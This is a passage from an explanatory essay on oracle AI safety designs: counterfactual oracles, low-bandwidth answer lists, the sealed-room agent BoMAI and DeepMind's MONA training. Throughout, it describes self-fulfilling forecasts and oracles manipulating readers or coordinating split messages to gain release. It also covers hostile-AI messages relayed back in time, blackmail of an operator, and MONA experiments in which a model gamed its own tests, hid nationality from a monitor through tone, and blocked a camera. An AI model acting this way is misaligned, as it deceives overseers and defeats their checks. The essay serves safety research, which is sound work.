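An ordinary oracle could do much better on the forecasts that people read, because announcing 1.75u would raise profits to 1.75u and leave no error. If its makers instead used the score S_g with g(o) = o², which leaves out the F² term of the squared error, its score would be 1.4uo + 0.2o². This grows without limit as o increases, so the oracle would always gain by forecasting larger profits. Under erasure, both scores lead to the honest forecast u.

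The experiment mainly confirms the algebra. Armstrong and O'Rorke chose the readers' reaction themselves, and their network was too small to model readers or plan to manipulate them.

### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes the design in more familiar terms. "Online" means that the system keeps learning while it is in use, and erasure means that the random draw has selected the current episode for training. When the draw does not select the episode, the oracle answers the question and learns nothing from what follows.

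The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed something close to this in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually train a system on old examples and then use it on new ones, where some of the old patterns may no longer hold. Under counterfactual oversight, developers pick a random sample of the cases the system meets in use, after it has answered them, and supply the correct answers. If the system cannot predict which cases they will pick, it cannot treat training cases differently from the rest.

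That guarantee is about averages, so, like the random checks that readers might make, it offers little protection against a terrible but very rare answer.

Rare erasure also makes learning slow. If a bank asks one question a day and one episode in a hundred is erased, it gets between three and four scored answers a year. To compensate, developers should train the oracle on historical records first and use erased episodes only to correct it as the world changes. They should also leave read episodes out of the training data instead of entering them as zeros, because thousands of zeros could easily train the oracle to treat good answers as worthless.

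Historical records alone may not determine what kind of oracle emerges. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that several policies can fit the same records equally well, with some predicting the real world and others a counterfactual one.

### Doing without real erasures

Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a causal diagram with two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in the first copy, which represents the actual world, but not in the second. The reward depends only on the second copy. Since no arrow leads from the actual world to the reward, the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, including by making self-fulfilling forecasts.

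The twin network shows what the oracle should optimise, but not how to measure it. If the lender has read the forecast, nobody can observe how the firm would have done without it. Random erasure solves this problem by sometimes deleting the forecast before the lender reads it, so that the firm's outcome in those cases can be observed.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) instead proposes erasing the answer entirely inside the oracle's own model of the world. The oracle can only display text on a screen. It learns its world model from a record of real events, but chooses its answer using an edited copy in which people always see a blank screen. It predicts what would happen two time steps later in that copy, finds the text that best describes the result, and displays that text on the real screen.

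Holtman's version always gives the lender an answer. This makes learning harder, because the system has to predict how people react to a blank screen from a record that contains no blank screens. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's version, random erasures provide those cases, and Holtman regards them as a form of exploration. He suggests substituting earlier cases in which people received the answer to an unrelated question. For example, someone who has just read a rainfall forecast knows no more about the firm's prospects than someone looking at a blank screen.

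This substitute should work for isolated questions, but less well if the same lender asked about the same firm every month, because last month's answer would still be affecting the firm. Without real erasures, nobody would observe an unread month and find the mistake. Holtman's version also needs a model of the world that engineers can edit separately from the part that chooses answers. A language model uses one trained network for everything, and does not obviously contain a separate model of the world.

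### Outcomes that a machine can measure

In an erased episode, an automatic system has to measure the outcome without anyone using the answer. This is easy for a share price, next month's rainfall or whether a firm survives. It is also possible for a formal proof, because a computer can check every step. But it can't be done for the design of a new kind of bridge, because nobody can build and test the bridge without looking at the design.

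Advice about what to do is an intermediate case. In *Contest*, his 2019 post inviting people to suggest questions for oracles, Armstrong imagines a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. In an erased episode nobody reads the oracle's answer, so the funder cannot score it by funding the team it names and seeing how that team performs. The funder instead promises that after an erasure it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. The oracle names the team it expects to beat a randomly chosen rival most consistently.

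An ideal maximiser would answer this question well, but a system that has to learn from experience might not, because the random choice would include the team it named in only about two of every million erasures. With ten candidate teams, the choice would include that team one time in five. The method therefore suits a shortlist much better than a million projects, unless the oracle has already learned a lot about research teams from other data.

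The oracle's owners also have to wait for each episode to end. If the question is about the firm's position in ten years, that takes ten years, and a few erased episodes could take up most of a career.

### A second oracle in the same world

Erasure hides only one oracle's answer. If the lender sees a blank screen and asks a different oracle, people still read an oracle's answer in the world where the first one went unread.

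Suppose two identical counterfactual oracles both forecast whether the firm will fail, each with its own random draw for erasure. When the first oracle's forecast is erased, the public nearly always sees the second oracle's forecast, q, so the first oracle's best answer is close to 0.3 + 0.5q. The second oracle is in the same position, so their answers agree only when q = 0.3 + 0.5q, which gives 0.6, the self-consistent forecast again. The exact answer is about 0.594, because one time in a hundred when the first forecast is erased, the second is erased too.

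Neither oracle has tried to influence anyone or seen a reader react to its own scored answers, but each has learned from the effects of the other's answers. If the firm's reaction function allowed several self-consistent forecasts, the pair could settle on any stable one.

The oracles' owners can prevent this by sharing a single draw, so that erasure hides all the forecasts about the firm at once. Each oracle would then forecast 0.3. Sharing a draw would be easy for two departments of one bank but much harder for competing companies in different countries, since each would have to give up its forecast on the same day, and any company that secretly kept its own would have an advantage over the others. Holtman notes the same problem for his version, in which the first oracle's answers become harder to interpret and use if people in the imagined world routinely turn to a second oracle when the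 screen is blank.

### The machine that reads the hidden answers

The automatic scorer still processes the hidden answers. An answer that damaged the scorer, or exploited a flaw in it to get full marks, would earn the oracle more reward than an honest forecast. People are not allowed to look at hidden answers during the episode, so nobody would notice the attack as it happened.

A critic on LessWrong argued that the design therefore moves the problem of manipulation without solving it, because developers who cannot protect a person from a superintelligence's messages now have to protect a machine from them. The objection is fair, but protecting the machine should be much easier. A program that subtracts one number from another and squares the result has no beliefs or wishes to exploit. Engineers can restrict its input to a number between 0 and 1 and prove that the program does nothing beyond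 this calculation.

That confidence shrinks as answers get more complex. To score a page of prose, the machine has to determine whether two texts mean roughly the same thing. The best tools for that are themselves trained models, which carefully chosen inputs can fool. Designers could use a cruder measure, such as counting shared words, but the oracle would then learn to match words rather than meaning.

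Scoring also depends on whatever measures the outcome, such as a stock exchange's price records. An oracle whose hidden answers stay sealed cannot tamper with those records, but someone who learned its forecast could. The hidden answer therefore has to stay secret until the reward is final. Reading it after that does not harm the oracle's incentives.

### An answer about a world the reader is not in

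Even if every safeguard works, the lender who reads "0.3" is dealing with a firm whose true probability of failure is now 0.45. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig uses this problem to object to counterfactual questions in general. He argues that once people have read an answer, the assumption that they never learn it is plainly false, and that they knew they would read it when they asked. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes a different world from the one they are in. He adds that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so an oracle that leaves out this effect omits what they most need to know.

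Real random erasures make the assumption a little less strange than he suggests, because when the lender asks, there is a one in a hundred chance that she will never see the answer. But once she has seen it, his objection applies in full. Armstrong concedes much of it, writing in *Contest* that a counterfactual oracle's answer is about "another world, that we don't inhabit".

The lender could correct the forecast herself. If she knows that publishing it raises the probability of failure by half the published figure, she can add 0.15 to the forecast of 0.3 and get 0.45. But that requires her to know how suppliers and other lenders will react, which may be harder to predict than anything she asked the oracle. The correction is easier if only she reads the forecast, because then she just has to consider her own behaviour.

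When people ask an oracle for warnings, they want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. As Holtman puts it, people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. Suppose a valley will flood, 200 people will die if nobody warns them, and each death in a published forecast prevents one death. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 200 deaths, so everyone leaves and nobody dies. The only self-consistent forecast is 100 deaths, and an oracle that published it would be exactly right but would leave 100 people to die.

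Heitzig's objection is strongest when the reader wants to know what will actually happen and her own reaction will strongly affect it. A founder deciding whether to leave her job cares about her chance of success after her investors have seen the forecast, but the oracle's 0.4 is an estimate of her chance if nobody reads it. The objection has little force when an answer is useful even if what it predicts never happens. For example, a correct proof is still correct if the mathematician who was predicted to write it never does.

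### What people suggested asking

Armstrong offered $1,000 in the 2019 contest, with $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle, $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, posted in June 2020, he wrote that the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work by telling people what they would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. Wei Dai won the counterfactual oracle prize for several such suggestions.

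One of them was to ask for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in some future period. After an erasure, the owners wait until the period is over. A machine learning model then compares the oracle's predicted posts with the real ones that readers voted highest, and the closer the match, the higher the oracle's reward. In all other episodes, researchers read the predicted posts at once. They might get a year's worth of ideas in an afternoon and begin the following year's work straight away.

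The text should also be fairly safe to read, because it resembles what the researchers would have written anyway. For the same reason, it can contain little that they would not have discovered themselves in that time. This use of the oracle gives them human research sooner, which could be very valuable, but not the insights of a superintelligence.

In another of Wei Dai's entries, the owners ask the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then do it. In an erased episode, a real committee meets and the machine compares the committee's recommendation with the oracle's answer. The committee may recommend asking the oracle another question, such as what would happen if the owners took a certain action. It can ask this about several actions and then ask what it would recommend if it knew all the predicted consequences. A system that only predicts people can therefore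 plan and act much faster than a committee could meet.

Wei Dai called this entry "Superintelligent Agents". The name fits because the owners carry out each recommendation as soon as it appears, without anyone reviewing it first. Even if each answer is an honest prediction of what sensible people would say, the system as a whole is still autonomous, and its safety depends on the imagined committee's judgement. That committee may have to judge actions whose consequences nobody has seen before.

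A contestant called evhub won $50 for using the oracle to answer questions that are too hard for one person. When the draw hides the answer to a question Q, a human answers Q instead, and may ask the oracle M about any other questions that would help. If H(Q | M) is the human's answer with this help and M(Q) is the oracle's hidden answer, the oracle's loss is

d(H(Q | M), M(Q)),

where d measures how different two texts are. The oracle therefore learns to predict what a person would say after consulting the oracle. As it improves, the person gets better help and can give better answers, which the oracle then learns to predict in turn. Researchers call this general approach iterated amplification.

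The human workload is small. Suppose each question has a one in a hundred chance of erasure, and a person who has to answer a question herself first asks five smaller ones, each with the same chance of needing a human answer. People then answer an average of about 1.05 questions for every hundred asked at the top level.

A commenter worried that the oracle might answer the smaller questions in a way that made the main answer easier to predict, because the person answering Q reads those answers and the oracle's reward for Q depends on what she then writes. The reply was that an oracle that cares only about its score on the current question would gain nothing by this, since its score on a smaller question does not depend on the main one. The proposal depends almost entirely on the oracle caring only about the current question, and evhub acknowledged that nothing in the scheme guarantees what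 a trained system will care about. Armstrong gave Christiano another $50 for a useful critique of the proposal.

### Messages from a hostile AI

A contestant called cousin_it suggested having the oracle predict a message from its owners' future selves. After an erasure, the owners watch events for a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. In episodes without an erasure, they read the oracle's prediction of that message a week early. It might contain scientific results or the location of an earthquake.

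The same contestant then found a serious flaw. The oracle predicts whatever text would be there at the end of the week, whoever wrote it. If a hostile AI would take control during that week, it would write the text, and an accurate oracle would pass it on even without any bad motive. People in a world the hostile AI has not reached would then read a message written to make them build that AI.

The risk from a single message is about as large as the risk of a takeover in the period the message covers. If a hostile AI has a one in 10,000 chance of gaining control within the week, and the oracle gives a typical message from the possible weeks ahead, roughly one message in 10,000 comes from such an AI. This would still add to the danger, because without the oracle people would face only the takeover itself. A single probability leaves much less room for a harmful message than a page of text does.

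Armstrong considered a worse case, in which the oracle also has a motive to influence its readers. After an erasure, a hostile AI that had taken control could open the sealed answer and make the outcome match it, giving the oracle a perfect score. An oracle that foresaw this would gain by writing answers that led readers to build that AI. This arrangement works only if the hostile AI is willing to spend effort in its own world for the sake of a world where the random draw came out differently. Philosophers call a version of this choice counterfactual mugging, and they disagree about whether a rational agent would make that sacrifice. The hostile AI must also be able to read the sealed answer, which breaks the assumption that erased answers have no effect.

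Several oracles could carry a message much further back in time. Suppose a hostile AI would appear in 30 days and each oracle predicts a week ahead. An oracle consulted on day 25 may reproduce the AI's message, and its readers may act on it or repeat it. An oracle consulted on day 20 predicts a world in which they do so, and its own readers get the message that day. Earlier oracles could relay the message in the same way until it reaches the present. Armstrong called this the "bucket chain" and awarded cousin_it $150 for finding it.

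The contestant first concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers. Others thought this too sweeping, because such oracles might sometimes still be the best option. The discussion led to a partial remedy in which everyone stops using oracles for a week whenever erasure hides the answer of an oracle that looks a week ahead. The week it predicts then contains no other oracle's answers, so nobody can relay a message through it. Because erasures are rare, owners could insure against the cost of the pause. The contestant accepted that this would break the chain, though a hostile AI that appeared within the week could still send a message back one step.

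The time lost to erasures depends on how many oracles there are. One oracle consulted daily, with its answer erased one time in a hundred, would be out of use about 6 per cent of the time. A hundred oracles with separate draws would produce about one erasure a day, and the pause would almost never end. The oracles would have to share a draw, as the two forecasting the failing firm did, or erasures would have to be much rarer, which would slow the oracles' learning.

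Armstrong also suggested agreeing on a date that no oracle may predict beyond, and using only oracles that look a few minutes ahead. A hostile AI would then have to appear, take control and reward the oracle within those minutes. The funder who wants to compare research teams after a year could not use such an oracle, but it could give long answers more safely.

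## Limiting what the oracle can say and how far ahead it plans

A counterfactual oracle may write pages of text, because nobody reads the answers that count for its reward. The low-bandwidth oracle, the other design that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, takes the opposite approach. People read every answer and the oracle earns reward for it, but it has to choose from a short list that its owners drew up in advance. (Bandwidth is an engineer's word for how much information a channel can carry.)

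### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke still assume the worst about the oracle's motives. It would give the output e, which leads people to release it, if it could. But e is not on L, the list of permitted answers, so the oracle does best by giving the highest-scoring answer on the list. In the most extreme version, L contains only "yes" and "no", and the owners ask a single question.

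The owners have to make sure that nothing in L is dangerous. If L has 32 entries, they can read each one and think about what it might lead someone to do. If they want to allow more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest message that could get the oracle released, and permitting only shorter messages. Nobody knows what K is, so cautious owners would have to set the limit well below their best guess.

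The oracle receives its reward after people have read the answer and acted on it. Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company comes r-th, the reward could be

(|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. With 20 companies, naming the winner earns 1, naming the company that comes third earns 17/19, or about 0.89, and naming the worst earns 0.

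The owners don't have to write down the rule for rewarding the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what the owners want, so the owners could look at the results and reward whatever they liked. This makes the oracle more flexible, but its score then measures approval instead of accuracy, so it gains from giving answers whose results impress the owners.

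### Counting bits

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. An answer from a list of |L| entries carries at most log₂|L| bits, and n answers carry at most n log₂|L| bits. The number of possible sequences of n answers is |L|ⁿ, which grows much faster with n than the number of bits does.

| What the oracle may say | Possible answers | Bits per answer | Bits after 20 questions |
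|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 | 32 |
| One of 32 options | 32 | 5 | 100 |
| A probability to three decimal places | 1,001 | 10 | 199 |
| Any 100 letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰ | 475 | 9,510 |

An oracle that answers only "yes" or "no" can produce more than a million different sequences of answers to twenty questions, so owners who approve both words have not approved everything it could say. Armstrong made this point in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warning that asking more questions and allowing more possible answers to each both give an oracle more chances to pass on a secret message. He added that the two partly offset each other, because people need to ask fewer follow-up questions after receiving a probability than after receiving a "yes".

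The count of bits in an answer has to include everything the oracle can vary. If the oracle can choose which second of a one-minute window its answer appears in, the timing carries almost six more bits. A strict design would therefore display every answer at a fixed time and in a fixed form.

Bits measure how many messages the oracle can choose between, but they don't measure how much each message matters. The word "yes" can have very large effects if the question is whether a bank is about to fail.

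### Two oracles with five bits each

Suppose the owners trust no message longer than five bits, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle chooses from 32 harmless answers, but together the answers can form 1,024 messages, one of which might persuade people to release both oracles.

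If release brings more reward than an honest answer, each oracle does best by supplying its half of the dangerous message, as long as it expects the other to do the same. If only one ten-bit message would lead to release, each oracle can identify it without communicating with the other. If several would, the oracles might choose halves that don't fit together, although two identical copies would probably choose the same message.

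The owners can prevent this if they can check the first half before asking for the second. They run one oracle, reward it, shut it down, and only then start the other. The first oracle's reward is final before anyone sees the complete message, so it gains nothing by giving half of any message other than the right answer.

Whether an oracle's owners can check one answer before asking for the next depends on the question. A water company looking for one leaking pipe among 1,024 could divide them into 32 districts of 32 pipes. It could ask which district has the leak, measure the flow there to check the answer, and then ask which pipe in that district is leaking. But if the owners want to know which of 1,024 codes opens a safe, they can't split the question this way, because half a code can't be tested. They would have to hear both answers before rewarding either.

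A single oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions raises the same problem, and it can easily coordinate its own answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the reward to be episodic, meaning that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer and gives no weight to the state of the world many questions later. Without this condition, limiting the oracle to a short list of answers only slows it down.

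### A one-bit answer that decides the outcome

Since people read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, those answers can come true because people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the best questions for this oracle are ones whose answers don't depend on anyone knowing them. They also accept a wider class, which they call top answer preserving. Let L include a blank answer, which means that the oracle says nothing. A question is top answer preserving if

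arg max E(score of o | people read a blank) = arg max E(score of o | people read o),

where "arg max" picks the answer o in L with the highest value. In words, the answer that would score best if nobody had heard anything is also the answer that scores best when people hear it. The low-bandwidth oracle then gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would.

The failing firm from the earlier examples does not meet this condition. It fails with probability 0.3 if nobody publishes a forecast and 0.3 + 0.5p if someone publishes a forecast of p. Suppose the oracle can answer only "yes, it will fail" or "no, it won't", and suppliers and lenders treat "yes" like a forecast of 1 and "no" like a forecast of 0. If they don't hear the answer, "no" is right with probability 0.7 and "yes" with probability 0.3. If they do hear it, "no" is still right with probability 0.7, but "yes" is right with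 probability 0.8. An oracle rewarded for being right therefore says "yes", and the firm's risk of failure rises from 30 to 80 per cent.

An unrestricted oracle scored by Brier loss would have forecast 1.0 and caused the same rise, so limiting the oracle to one bit did not reduce the harm in this case. The limit also ruled out 0.6, the only forecast that would have been accurate once published.

The condition holds if readers react less strongly. With the reaction 0.3 + sp, "yes" is right with probability 0.3 + s, so it beats "no" only when s is greater than 0.4. But to find out whether s is greater than 0.4, the owners need to know how people will react, and an oracle's designers usually don't.

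Even a question that passes the test can be harmful to ask, because the test ensures only that the oracle doesn't gain by switching to a different answer, not that answering leaves the world unchanged. Suppose another firm fails with probability 0.6 if nobody hears an answer, and 0.9 if people hear "yes". "Yes" is the best answer in both cases, so the question is top answer preserving, but answering it makes the firm 50% more likely to fail.

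Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it. The share-price question could easily be one of them. If investors rush to buy whichever company the oracle names, and this always lifts it to first place, every answer earns full reward, so the oracle chooses the winner instead of predicting it.

### Judging a project against a random one

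Some useful questions have no obvious right answer, even in hindsight. A funder might ask which of ten research projects is most likely to succeed, fund the one the oracle names, and find a year later that it has produced three decent papers. The funder has nothing to compare this result with, so it can't tell whether the oracle chose well.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the project the oracle names along with another that the funder picks at random from the list. The oracle's reward is how much better its project does than the other one. A good or bad year for the whole field affects both projects, so it largely cancels out. On average, the reward is the difference between the named project's performance and the mean of the other nine, so the oracle does best by naming the strongest of the ten.

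This version gives a score for every question, unlike the counterfactual version, which needs an erasure and two random teams. However, the funder always pays for a random project too.

The comparison is fair only if the oracle's choice doesn't affect how the projects perform. Good researchers might want to join a team that a famous oracle has picked, and then almost any project it named would beat a random one. A funder could reduce this effect by having a computer award both grants and keeping secret which team the oracle chose. Hiding the choice from the judges would also help, since they might otherwise see more merit in work they expect to be better.

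### Could a yes-or-no oracle steer events over many questions?

According to one argument against low-bandwidth oracles, limiting each answer achieves nothing in the long run. Suppose a superintelligent oracle can only say "yes" or "no", and has a goal of its own. It answers correctly until people trust it completely. At some point it works out a procedure that people could carry out to achieve its goal. A procedure is a finite set of instructions, so a finite string of zeros and ones can encode it, and a sequence of yes-or-no answers can spell out that string. The oracle gives those answers, and people, who trust the oracle but cannot see as far ahead, carry out the procedure.

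Yes-or-no answers can spell out any message, but only if someone decodes them. Choosing among all texts of 100 letters and spaces takes slightly more than 475 bits, so 476 answers are enough for any of them. Nobody would ask an honest oracle hundreds of questions like "is the first bit of your instructions a 1?" and write down the replies unless they wanted the instructions. A criminal might do this to get a dangerous program out of a restricted oracle, and the restriction would only slow him down. This kind of misuse is a serious problem, but it doesn't involve the oracle manipulating its readers.

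If people ask ordinary questions instead, the oracle has much less freedom. When someone asks whether a number is prime, only one answer is true, and giving the false one to continue a coded message risks the oracle's reputation. It can choose freely only where nobody could tell which answer was right. Even if it hid a program in its replies, readers would not know there was a program to run.

A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on code. Suppose a city asks 20 questions while planning its future, such as whether a new reservoir would pay for itself or whether the port will still be busy in 2050. If each answer decides between two policies, the oracle is choosing among more than a million combinations of policies. The officials understand every answer and follow it for sensible reasons, but may not notice the answers' combined effect on the city. Such steering, which Armstrong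 had already warned about, is a more realistic danger than a secret program, and it gets worse as the answers become harder to check.

Both versions assume the oracle has a goal that spans many questions. Such an oracle gives honest answers early because it expects people's trust to be useful later. An oracle whose goal covers only the current episode has no reason to build trust, or to adjust its answer about the port to fit what it will say about the reservoir. It may still choose a single answer that makes itself come true, as with the failing firm, but it won't combine twenty answers into a plan.

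Owners can write all their questions in advance, so that no answer can affect what they ask next. Armstrong also suggested resetting the oracle after each run, which prevents some long-term plans because the oracle can't remember them. But the oracle still has the same goal after a reset. An oracle that is given question 57 with no memory of the others is in much the same position as one of the two five-bit oracles, and may be able to work out what its other copies would have said.

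He also suggested a high discount rate, which makes future reward count for less. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 and release earns 1,000, and each question of delay divides a reward's value by 100. Release four questions from now is worth only 0.00001, but release on the next question is worth 10, which is still more than an honest answer earns now. Discounting discourages long plans more than short ones, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. A firm cut-off at the end of the episode is safer because no reward after it counts, however large.

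### A room that ends the episode when its door opens

Researchers call a system myopic if it optimizes only for reward in the current episode. The low-bandwidth oracle needs myopia in addition to its short list. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) made myopia the main safeguard and dropped the list. Its agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), can write any text up to a maximum length.

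The computer running BoMAI is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. Information can leave the room only through its one door. If the operator presses the button to leave, the computer fills in the remaining steps with a reward of 0 and ends the episode before the door opens.

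BoMAI's text can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves the room. By then the episode's rewards are final. BoMAI chooses its text only to maximise those rewards, so it gains nothing from effects outside the room, which is why Cohen and colleagues call it "unambitious". They present it as an exception to instrumental convergence, since any power it might seek is limited to the room.

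BoMAI's reward, like the counterfactual oracle's, is settled before its answer can change the outside world. But an operator reads BoMAI's answers while it is still earning reward, so it is suitable for arguments, proofs and research plans, which the operator can judge on the spot. It is much less suitable for forecasts. The operator can't wait in the room for a month to see whether a bank fails, and so could reward a forecast only for seeming reasonable.

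Cohen and colleagues describe a gap in their own argument. BoMAI has to learn from experience what its reward depends on, and it might conclude that the reward is either the number the operator types or the number the computer's memory eventually holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit the evidence equally well. But under the memory theory, BoMAI would have reason to trick the operator into starting a process after he leaves that ends with someone changing the stored number to the maximum.

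Their remedy is to make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to work out what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half and the memory theory needs 20 more units than the true one, it starts about a million times less likely. A theory has to model the outside world during the episode only if that world affects the episode's reward. Otherwise, it can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens and compute what happened there afterwards, when memory use isn't penalised.

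Cohen and colleagues then prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless theories approaches 1. They assume that every sufficiently accurate but harmful theory needs more memory than the true one. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter looked for evidence of this in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) by recording the smallest neural network that did better than average on each of ten simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks, from 8 units for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24.

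That is weak support, and they call it preliminary. Two of the tasks had 24 variables each, yet one needed a network four times as wide as the other, so something besides the number of variables was affecting the results. A better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but they had found no such data.

The proof also covers only BoMAI's eventual behavior. For the earlier period, there is an informal argument that BoMAI would quickly learn that opening the door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to plan anything there. This is plausible, but nobody can test it by running BoMAI, because the exact version would have to simulate the whole world and many alternative worlds.

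### What can still go wrong inside the room

BoMAI's reward comes from the operator's judgement, so it has an incentive to be convincing. It will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a failure that people can fix by trial and error, because an agent with no aims outside the room isn't plotting anything. If a solution proves faulty, a better-informed team can go in and ask for the strongest argument against the next proposal before accepting it.

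That is reassuring about takeover but less so about ordinary harm. If the operator builds a reactor from a convincing design with a hidden flaw, people may die when it fails, even though BoMAI had no incentive to get it built.

They consider blackmail a more serious concern. BoMAI might threaten to cause a disaster outside unless the operator gives it full reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call the disaster off. They reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by going home and doing nothing. This works if he recognises the threat, but if he has unknowingly agreed to do something harmful, he won't know what to avoid.

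The 2021 paper proposes two variants meant to make answers correct, not just convincing. In one, two agents in the sealed room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and the operator's verdict decides which one earns the reward. Both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that a false argument is hard to defend against an intelligent opponent.

The other variant has no reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability for it. A log later records which events happened. The agent tries to say things that improve the operator's predictions, but it predicts the log as if its words could not affect it. It therefore has no incentive to make events easier to predict. This assumption is deliberate, even though it is false if the agent's words do affect events.

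### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

BoMAI ignores everything after the door opens, but it can still plan over many steps within an episode. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a stricter form of myopia on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained models to consider only the reward for their next step. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".)

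Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action according to

reward now + expected sum of all later rewards,

whereas MONA uses

reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate, made before anyone sees the outcome, of how useful the action will be in the long run. A system trained this way can still be rewarded for taking steps that help in the distant future, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

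MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through several steps that work only in combination and that its designers would not have wanted. The two five-bit oracles are an example. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control them all.

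The researchers compared the two methods in three tasks. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward if the tests were correct and the program passed them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the problem properly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. Under MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, although both methods used the same scores.

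Another task is closer to the problem of an oracle whose answers contain hidden messages. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. A second model, acting as a monitor, penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

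The model trained in the ordinary way learned to use the tone of its summary to get the applicant's nationality past the monitor. One applicant was a teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by only $355 a year. When the application said she was Welsh, the summary presented these figures as a good sign, and when it said she was English, the summary warned that she had very little to spare. Changing the nationality changed this model's decisions but not those of the model trained with MONA, which were about as good as possible without nationality information.

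The model developed a code without being told to. Early in training, its slanted summaries would also have influenced a decision-maker that was not learning alongside it, but it later found a better method that depended on the two steps working together. The result supports Armstrong and O'Rourke's worry about dividing a message between answers. It also suggests that an oracle writing in prose could convey extra information through its tone, even if a monitor approved every sentence.

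The monitor may have mattered less than it seems. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still left it out. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The programming task was also unusual because they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

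In the last task, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole on a simple grid. The episode ended when a camera detected a block going in, so an agent that obstructed the camera's view could push in two blocks and score twice. With good approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents that looked further ahead learned to obstruct the camera. When the researchers made the approval less reliable, an agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, which narrowed the range of safe settings.

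### Approval must come before the outcome

In another version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the outcome instead of the overseer's estimate as approval for the summary. The agent still planned only one step ahead, but it again learned to convey nationality through tone, because slanted summaries led the frozen copy to make better-scoring decisions.

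An oracle described as myopic can still be rewarded for influencing events if its owners wait to see how a forecast turns out before approving it. Suppose the oracle predicts that a firm will fail, and suppliers abandon the firm because of the forecast. Approving the forecast because the firm failed then rewards the answer that caused the failure. An overseer who judges the forecast before publishing it does not create this incentive, but she cannot use the outcome, which is the best evidence of whether the forecast was accurate.

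She could ask someone better informed for the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, but warn that these could bring the problem back. Traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality, realise that using it would lead to profitable decisions, and bid up the approval without telling anyone why.

Relying on human foresight also limits what a system can learn. If the approval matches what an expert could expect to achieve from each point onwards, MONA provably does at least as well as the expert. But a system trained this way would probably never have found the 37th move in a 2016 game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder until they saw it win. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for much more capable systems than those available in January 2025. They did not recommend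 it for systems of that time, whose mistakes they considered detectable and not yet catastrophic.

MONA does not prevent harm that takes only one step. Under the incentive proof, the agent still has a reason to influence whoever gives the approval, so it may flatter a user or make a bad answer sound wise. MONA also does not guarantee that a system won't carry out a longer scheme. The first step might happen to score well by itself, or earlier training might have given the system aims that MONA doesn't remove.

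Designers therefore have to make each step small enough that nothing unacceptable can happen within it. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to severely constrain systems far more capable than people, and they do not know how small the steps would have to be. An oracle's smallest possible step is a single answer, but if it is asked whether a bank with nervous depositors will survive the week, answering "no" may be enough to close the bank.

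## Training a predictor that has no stake in its effects

Random erasure, short lists of answers and sealed rooms change what an oracle can gain by influencing its readers. They work only if the trained oracle pursues the reward its makers chose and nothing else. Training does not guarantee this, because it strengthens whatever produced good answers to the training questions, and oracles with different aims can give the same answers to those questions.

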